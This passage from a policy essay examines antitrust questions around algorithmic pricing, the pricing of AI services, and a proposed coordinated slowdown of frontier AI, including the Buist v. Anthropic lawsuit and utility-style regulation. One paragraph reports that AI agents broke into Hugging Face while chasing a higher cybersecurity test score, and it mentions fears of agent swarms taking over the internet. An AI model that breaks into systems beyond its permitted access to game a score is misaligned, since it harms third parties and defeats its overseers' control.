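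AB 325 also makes it easier to bring a case. Buyers suing under California's antitrust law must make a conspiracy plausible, but their complaint need not include facts that tend to rule out independent action. The earlier federal suit against the memory-chip makers failed because the plaintiffs did not show more than parallel conduct. Some companies may now face expensive litigation because they happened to buy the same popular program as a competitor, although plaintiffs must still prove the conspiracy or coercion at trial.

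New York's law, in force since December 2025, covers only rented homes but goes further there. It restricts landlords' use of software that gathers rents or lease terms from several owners and recommends what to charge, whether or not the information is public. It would therefore cover a program that only reads advertisements, which the federal settlement with RealPage allows. This makes the law harder to evade, but it also forbids some software that does only what a diligent landlord could do by reading advertisements. RealPage has sued to block the law, arguing that advice about prices is protected speech.

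### Programs that nobody shares

All these rules depend on something competitors share, whether private data, a supplier or an agreement. Suppose two petrol stations buy different pricing software, and each program reads the other station's price from its sign and learns that price cuts are unprofitable. The stations share no confidential data or algorithm and have no agreement. They may still earn the higher margins that Assad and colleagues found, and neither AB 325 nor the Sherman Act offers an obvious remedy. A ban on sharing data would not help much in a market where everyone already publishes prices.

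Some economists therefore want the law to look at the pricing rule itself. Clark and Ershov explain that courts have concentrated on communication because they cannot read a manager's mind, whereas a company's pricing program exists as code that an authority can examine. The authority could identify rules that make collusion more likely, such as retaliating against every price cut, and forbid them.

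The difficulty is that competitive sellers also respond to price cuts. A station that ignored its neighbour's discount would lose customers, and a rule against matching would protect whoever cut first from competition. The Ninth Circuit made a related point when it said that antitrust law does not require a business "to turn a blind eye" to information that its competitors also have. A program that has learned its strategy also may not contain a line of code that an inspector could remove, because the strategy may be spread over thousands of numbers.

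Testing the program avoids the second problem. Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities could run it in simulated markets before a company uses it, cut a competitor's price and see how it responds. A program that answered with a long price war and then returned to a high price would fail. But the test would miss programs that keep prices high without retaliating, which the experiments with learning algorithms showed is possible. Programs that keep learning may also behave differently after the test, especially against competitors that the authority did not include.

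Germany's Monopolies Commission, an independent body that advises the government, suggested in 2018 that if evidence of harm grew, the law might shift the burden of proof, so that a company involved in an infringement would have to show that its software had not contributed to it. The commission also suggested making software suppliers liable. This second idea seems more practical, because suppliers are better placed than a petrol station to explain how their product sets prices. Both proposals still require an infringement, and there may never be one when pricing programs act independently.

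A simpler measure is to slow the software down. Austria lets petrol stations raise their prices only once a day, at noon. Limiting cuts as well as increases to once a day would give a station that undercuts its neighbour a whole day of extra sales before the neighbour could respond. But by the first section's arithmetic, patient sellers who can react every day still lose more from a lasting price war than they gain from one day of undercutting. A daily limit would therefore make tacit collusion only slightly harder between two stations on the same road, and it would also stop them from passing on a fall in costs immediately.

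Any of these rules could remove software that helps buyers. The Third Circuit cites work by the economists Jeanine Miklós-Thal and Catherine Tucker, who found that better forecasts can tempt sellers to undercut each other when demand is high. A general ban would also cover sellers who did no harm, such as the German stations whose margins did not rise.

An authority could instead intervene only where prices have risen. Britain's CMA can already do so through a market investigation, and since 2023 Germany's Federal Cartel Office has had a similar power over markets where competition has persistently failed. The office receives every station's prices, so it could repeat the German study continuously and look for towns where margins rose after all the stations had changed their software. It would still have to choose a remedy. Requiring one station to switch programs might restore competition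 for only about a year, until the new program had also learned to keep prices high.

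## AI services: falling prices, a lawsuit over slowing down, and proposals for utility rules

Companies that sell AI models resemble the automated producers in the earlier sections. They spend heavily on training a model before the first sale, and each further sale costs them only some computing time. If AI comes to do most work, what they charge will also be part of the price of everything else.

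Suppose that AI services make up 30% of every firm's costs, goods and services from other firms 50%, and land, minerals and the like 20%. If the price of AI doubles, a firm's own AI bill adds 30% to its costs. Its suppliers face the same increase and pass it on, as do their suppliers, so a product that sold for 100 rises to 160. If AI sold for four times what it costs to run, as it does with two sellers in the first section's quantity example, the product would sell for 280.

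### What machine labour is worth and what it costs

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes contrasts two textbook arguments about the price of machine labour once machines can do any job, assuming free markets and no AI takeover. In the first, the price matches the value of the work. Machines would keep finding valuable things to do, as capable, enterprising workers do, so chips, electricity and robots would stay expensive and people could still earn good wages. In the second, the price falls to the cost of producing the labour. Factories make more and more chips and robots, and get cheaper at it with practice, until a person competing with them cannot earn enough to eat.

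In an ordinary market the two arguments lead to the same conclusion, because producers expand until the last unit is worth just what it costs. Machine labour might never reach that point, because AI workers would found companies that want more AI workers and would also build the factories that make them. Demand and supply would both keep growing, and the price would depend on which was growing faster. Byrnes expects the price to end up low, but he thinks people who predict this need to argue for it. The memory shortage of 2026 is a small example of demand growing faster than factories can supply it.

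Both arguments leave out who owns the machines. Suppose a person charges $50 for a job that an AI agent can do with $2 of computing. Sellers who compete on price would charge about $2, plus enough to recover the cost of training. A single owner would charge just under $50. If anyone can download a free model that does the job with $5 of computing, the owner cannot charge much more than $5. If the free model can't do the job, the limit is $50 again.

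Economic models of an automated economy usually fix the number of sellers in advance. The simulation by Continuations, for example, compares a market of two firms with one of thirty. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, a 2024 paper about wages by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, assumes competitive markets, in which nobody can gain by holding back output. In the paper, wages depend on a race between automation and investment in machines, like the one Byrnes describes. Wages collapse once machines can do every task, and can fall earlier if automation outpaces investment. In a model with one owner, the displaced workers would also face higher prices.

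In *Concentrating Intelligence*, also from 2024, Korinek and Jai Vipra found fierce competition among the leading developers, but also large economies of scale and scope, because a company can train a model once and sell it to everyone, and one general model serves many purposes. The leaders also need chips, data and engineers that are in short supply. Korinek and Vipra worry that the market could tip towards one company whose lead helps it get further ahead, and that companies which own both a model and something their rivals depend on could use their control of one to protect their position in the other.

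Rising training costs do not necessarily reduce the number of sellers, because the market is growing too. In the first section's example, doubling the fixed cost to 1,000 left room for only one seller under quantity competition. If demand also grows, so that the price is 190 − Q instead of 100 − Q, there is room for four.

### Cheap old models and scarce new ones

The price of AI at a given level of ability has fallen rapidly. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* tracked the price of matching GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, on a test of general knowledge. That price fell from $20 per million tokens (the word fragments in which AI companies measure text) in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024. In March 2025 the research group Epoch AI reported that the price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions had fallen about 40-fold a year. On other tests the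 price fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. These declines reflect both lower costs and lower margins, so they do not show how close prices are to costs.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make it hard to keep charging high prices for older capabilities. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open-weight model, R1, and charged $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI was charging $60 for o1, a model of similar ability. DeepSeek could not have kept its price far above cost either, because any company with enough chips could also offer R1. That June OpenAI cut the price of o3, o1's successor, by 80%.

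Far fewer companies sell the best models. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A buyer who can wait a year therefore pays a price set by many sellers, while one who needs the latest model, perhaps because competitors already use it, has to choose among a handful of companies.

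Buyers' total bills have risen even as the price per token has dropped, probably because people now give AI longer and harder jobs and want the newest models to do them. Gizmodo's *Anthropic accused of misleading users over soaring AI costs in new lawsuit* reports that companies such as Amazon and Uber have limited their employees' use of AI because of its cost, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the expense "a huge issue" for business customers. Open models have gained users over the same period.

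Computing power also limits what the companies can sell. PYMNTS's *Claude Max Customer Sues Anthropic Over Usage Limits* contrasts an AI subscription with Netflix, which spends almost nothing to serve one more customer. Every request from a heavy AI user costs the company money, and daily limits have become common. These limits are weak evidence of either scarcity or supply restriction, since a company with plenty of chips would also want to limit customers whose use costs far more than their flat fee.

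Contracts can restrict computing power as well. In *Bryant et al v Microsoft Corporation Complaint* (2025), ChatGPT subscribers alleged that Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI harmed OpenAI and raised prices by making it use only Microsoft's cloud. The judge dismissed the antitrust claim but would not send the dispute to arbitration, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*.

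Investors seem to be betting that the price will stay well above cost, or that volumes will be enormous. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was promoting a potential market of $30 trillion before its share sale. That figure is about a quarter of the world's annual output, and it reflects the value of machine labour more than its cost.

### The proposal to slow down

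In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the breach had made OpenAI pause its own training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He also said that companies might have to pace AI development to give society time to adapt.

On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that the whole industry slow down. One reason was that AI had begun to speed up the building of better AI. Amodei also feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like OpenAI's could take over much of the internet. Under his plan, each leading company would first give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress,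 and finally governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei called some forms of the second "legally challenging" and said they would need government support.

Slowing down together would pay even if AI were perfectly safe. Suppose two companies each earn $10 billion a year. Training a better model costs $6 billion and takes $8 billion of sales from a rival that has not trained one. Each company's profit, in billions of dollars, is then:

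| | Rival trains | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| Company trains | 4 | 12 |
| Company waits | 2 | 10 |

A company earns more by training whatever its rival does, so both train and earn $4 billion. If they could agree to wait, each would earn $10 billion, but customers would lose the better models and get nothing in return. The table leaves out the danger to the public, so the same agreement could be an honest attempt to prevent a disaster or a way to save $6 billion. Amodei argues that coordinated pacing would gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

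The agreement would also be fairly easy to sustain if each company could see the other's actions. A company that broke it would gain 2 once and lose 6 in every later round, so a discount factor of 0.25 is enough to sustain it. But a company can train a model in secret and release it later, which is why Amodei describes the evaluators as the key to verifying any commitment. They would check compliance with a safety agreement as Albert Fink's men in the rail yards did for the railway cartel, but with far better access.

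### *Buist v. Anthropic*

Six days after the essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in a federal court in northern California. They pay for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok and want to represent all such subscribers in the United States. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of their products, which would violate section 1 of the Sherman Act (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). The plaintiffs want triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

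The plaintiffs, who have no leaked e-mails or inside witnesses, say the companies proposed, accepted and confirmed the agreement in public. In their account, Amodei's essay was the offer, and the favourable replies from Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis on the same day were the acceptance. Two days later Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an antitrust exemption or new legislation. The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said its work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind was already several weeks old. The plaintiffs also cite Amodei's remark that some safety talks would need a narrow antitrust waiver as evidence that the companies knew the risk.

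The plaintiffs say the coordination began in July, when senior employees of several companies signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the government to support a global effort (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They accept that any company may slow down on its own for safety, but object to the companies deciding together and say subscribers will get less for their money. None of the four companies immediately responded when the Associated Press asked for comment the day after the filing.

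These plaintiffs have more evidence of communication than the buyers of memory chips, who have no messages between the producers. But the public statements may show only that four executives thought the industry should slow down, not that they promised to do so. Talks about test methods or security breaches would not restrict output. The companies can also point out that Amodei was asking for government action. In 1961, in a case about railways that had campaigned together against truckers, the Supreme Court held that competitors may lobby jointly even for laws that reduce competition. That ruling protects a campaign for legislation, but not a private agreement to slow down in the meantime.

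Harm will also be difficult to prove. A subscriber would have to show how good the next model would have been, and when it would have appeared, without the alleged agreement. The harm could have occurred without any change in the subscription price. An injunction might be more realistic than damages, since the plaintiffs would have to show a threatened loss but not its exact size.

### Anthropic's delay

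Anthropic later slowed down on its own. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of building its next model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company wanted time to improve its security and its models' alignment, meaning how far they act on human intentions. No incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic has also paused general release of new frontier models until its safeguards against misuse improve. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that the company will also wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones.

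If Anthropic is three months ahead of a rival, a six-week pause uses up about half of its lead. In the table above, a company that waits while its rival trains earns 2 instead of 4. Yet Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news. Investors may have expected other companies to follow, thought a safer reputation would bring in customers, or welcomed lower spending over the winter. We can't tell which from one share price movement, especially for a company that had been publicly traded for less than two weeks.

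Anthropic's delay looks like the kind of independent decision that the *Buist* plaintiffs say they accept. It could still help the plaintiffs if other companies announced similar delays soon afterwards, because Judge Wise treated a step that is costly for a company acting alone as possible evidence of an agreement among the memory makers. Anthropic can answer that it explained its reasons in public and accepted the cost without knowing what its rivals would do.

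### Restricting output and preventing harm

A joint pause by AI labs could be illegal "per se" in the United States, meaning that courts would condemn it without hearing any justification. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm, but that price-fixing and agreements to limit output are usually illegal per se. An agreement to stop developing and releasing products has the form of an output limit.

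Felstead applies this to a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Companies would test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop work and tell the others, who would pause similar models until someone had dealt with the danger. Letting each company decide for itself whether to pause carries little legal risk, but gives little reason to expect the others to stop. A formal contract carries the greatest legal risk. Separate agreements between each company and a common auditor are easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still hold back another's product. Commitments, checks and penalties make a pause more likely to last, but also prove that an agreement exists.

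The case for allowing it anyway is that competition does not protect people who are neither buyers nor sellers. In the first section's market, suppose each unit also does 30 of harm to such people. Competing firms sell 90 units at a price of 10, and many of those units are worth less to their buyers than the cost and the harm together. The best output is 60, and a cartel would sell 45. Counting everyone's gains and losses, the total value is about 1,350 under competition, 1,690 under the cartel and 1,800 at the best output. If the harm is only 10 a unit, the best output rises to 80, but the cartel still sells 45 because it considers only its profit. The total value is then about 2,590 under the cartel and 3,150 under competition. In this example the cartel improves on competition only when the harm exceeds 22.5 a unit.

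A court that wanted to weigh safety in this way would have to estimate the harm, which AI researchers disagree about. It might also lack the authority to consider safety at all. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering was dangerous. The Supreme Court called this a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about risks as large and widespread as those of advanced AI, but that lawyers would still have good reason to advise a company against joining.

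That ruling is a sound guide for most industries, since almost any cartel can claim that low prices are dangerous. It fits AI less well if the danger comes from the product itself, as in the Hugging Face attack, and mostly affects third parties. Even so, AI companies are poor judges of how long a pause should last, because each extra month could save them money whether or not it made anyone safer.

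### Officials and scholars on an exemption

AI companies have asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The term "moat-digging" suggests that the administration sees the request as a way to keep newcomers out. Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chair Andrew Ferguson has doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Companies could consistently ask for both if they want binding rules but expect them to take years, but an incumbent seeking protection from competition would also ask for both.

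Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports a similar view from Europe, while a senior American official said enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem.

Among critics outside government, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse. Their paper, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, proposes rules for safety talks until the federal government acts. Karpf agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but he does not want the industry to police itself. He points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race, so a slowdown would suit it better than its rivals.

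Antitrust specialists surveyed for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) mostly rejected an exemption too, but many wanted guidance. One warned of "a long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards" in the name of safety. Several recommended business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies in advance whether it would challenge a plan. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller also argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. But a letter would be of limited use against a suit like *Buist* because it doesn't stop private plaintiffs from suing, and state attorneys general may also disagree with federal policy.

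Competitors have had little federal guidance on cooperation since December 2024, when the DOJ and FTC withdrew their general guidelines. In February 2026 the agencies began an inquiry into replacing them (DLA Piper's *DOJ and FTC seek public input on new competitor collaboration guidelines* (2026)). The free-market group CEI asked them to cover AI safety and security. The International Center for Law & Economics told them that uncertainty may already have limited safety testing. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models already on sale, although it is most useful to find a dangerous flaw before release.

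Felstead thinks the cleanest solution would be a law that made every developer stop at a defined level of danger, because companies that obey a statute are not conspiring. China made a similar distinction for polysilicon. Its regulator forbade producers to agree on output, while the government limited the energy their plants could use. Amodei's second essay proposes such a law for AI, with risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI may improve itself and a general power to control the pace of development. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that the government could block the training or release of models that became more capable without becoming safer.

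A statute would address the accusation that companies conspired to slow down, but not the accusation that they are trying to keep out competitors. Tests and audits are fixed costs, which are a greater burden for a newcomer than for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Existing companies could also lobby for a pace that suited them. Public hearings and judicial review would at least give customers and smaller rivals a chance to object, which a private agreement would not.

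### AI as a utility

Utility rules aim to make AI widely available, unlike safety rules, which would let the government hold it back. The best-known proposal comes from the law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, they treat AI as a stack of industries, from chips and cloud computing up to models and applications. They argue that several layers are already concentrated, and that the companies controlling them can exploit or exclude the businesses that depend on them.

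Narechania and Sitaraman draw their remedies mostly from the law of railways, telephones and power grids. A rule of equal treatment would stop a cloud company from giving its own AI developer better prices or earlier access to chips than it gave a rival. Structural separation would go further and forbid a cloud company to own an AI developer. Illinois used a mild version in 1870, when it made railways deliver grain to any elevator their tracks could reach. They also favour a public option, in which the government would provide computing power or models itself.

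These remedies address the vertical integration that worries Korinek and Vipra, and they would be easier to enforce than a price limit because a regulator can check whether two customers pay the same without knowing what either should pay. But equal treatment does not lower a high price. It can also help sellers collude, because a company that must offer every customer the same discount has less reason to offer one. Section 4 of the Interstate Commerce Act may have had that effect on long-distance railway rates.

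Limiting prices directly would be much harder for AI than it was for electricity, because rivals may overtake an AI model within months, while a power station lasts for decades. Suppose a company spends $6 billion on a model that will be obsolete in a year and $4 billion on running it. With an 8% return on an average of $3 billion of unrecovered capital, a state commission would let it collect about $10.2 billion. If it expects to sell 1,000 trillion tokens, the price is about $10 per million. If the hearing took nine months and the price of the same ability fell 40-fold a year, rivals would be charging about 65 cents by the end of it. A British-style price cap would have to fall by more than 97% a year to keep up.

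For older models, a price limit would be mostly useless because competition lowers prices faster than any regulator could. The best models are more like the Chicago grain elevators, which provided a necessity, had few owners and left customers no practical alternative. A limit on their prices could prevent a few sellers from charging nearly what a human worker costs. But if those sellers are already using all their computing power, the limit would not increase the supply of AI. It would move money from the sellers to the customers who got served, and somebody would have to choose those customers. A lower price would also leave less money for developing the next model, which customers may value more than a discount on this one. As with electricity, a formula that pays a return on capital would reward companies for buying more chips than they need.

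Utilities must usually serve everyone, which conflicts with the reasons for pausing. A company under that duty might have to sell a model it thought too dangerous for general release, unless the rules made an exception for safety. Like the court in *Buist*, the regulator would then need to judge whether the danger was real or the company was holding back a product to keep its price up.

Crane's alternative to price limits is to dictate the goals of the companies' AI systems. This seems premature while several developers are within months of one another and free models follow within a year. A public option would keep some pressure on prices if those rivals disappeared, but the government would have to pay for a new model every few months to stay close to the best ones. Ensuring equal access to chips and cloud computing costs much less, and it protects the newcomers whose competition makes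 price limits unnecessary.
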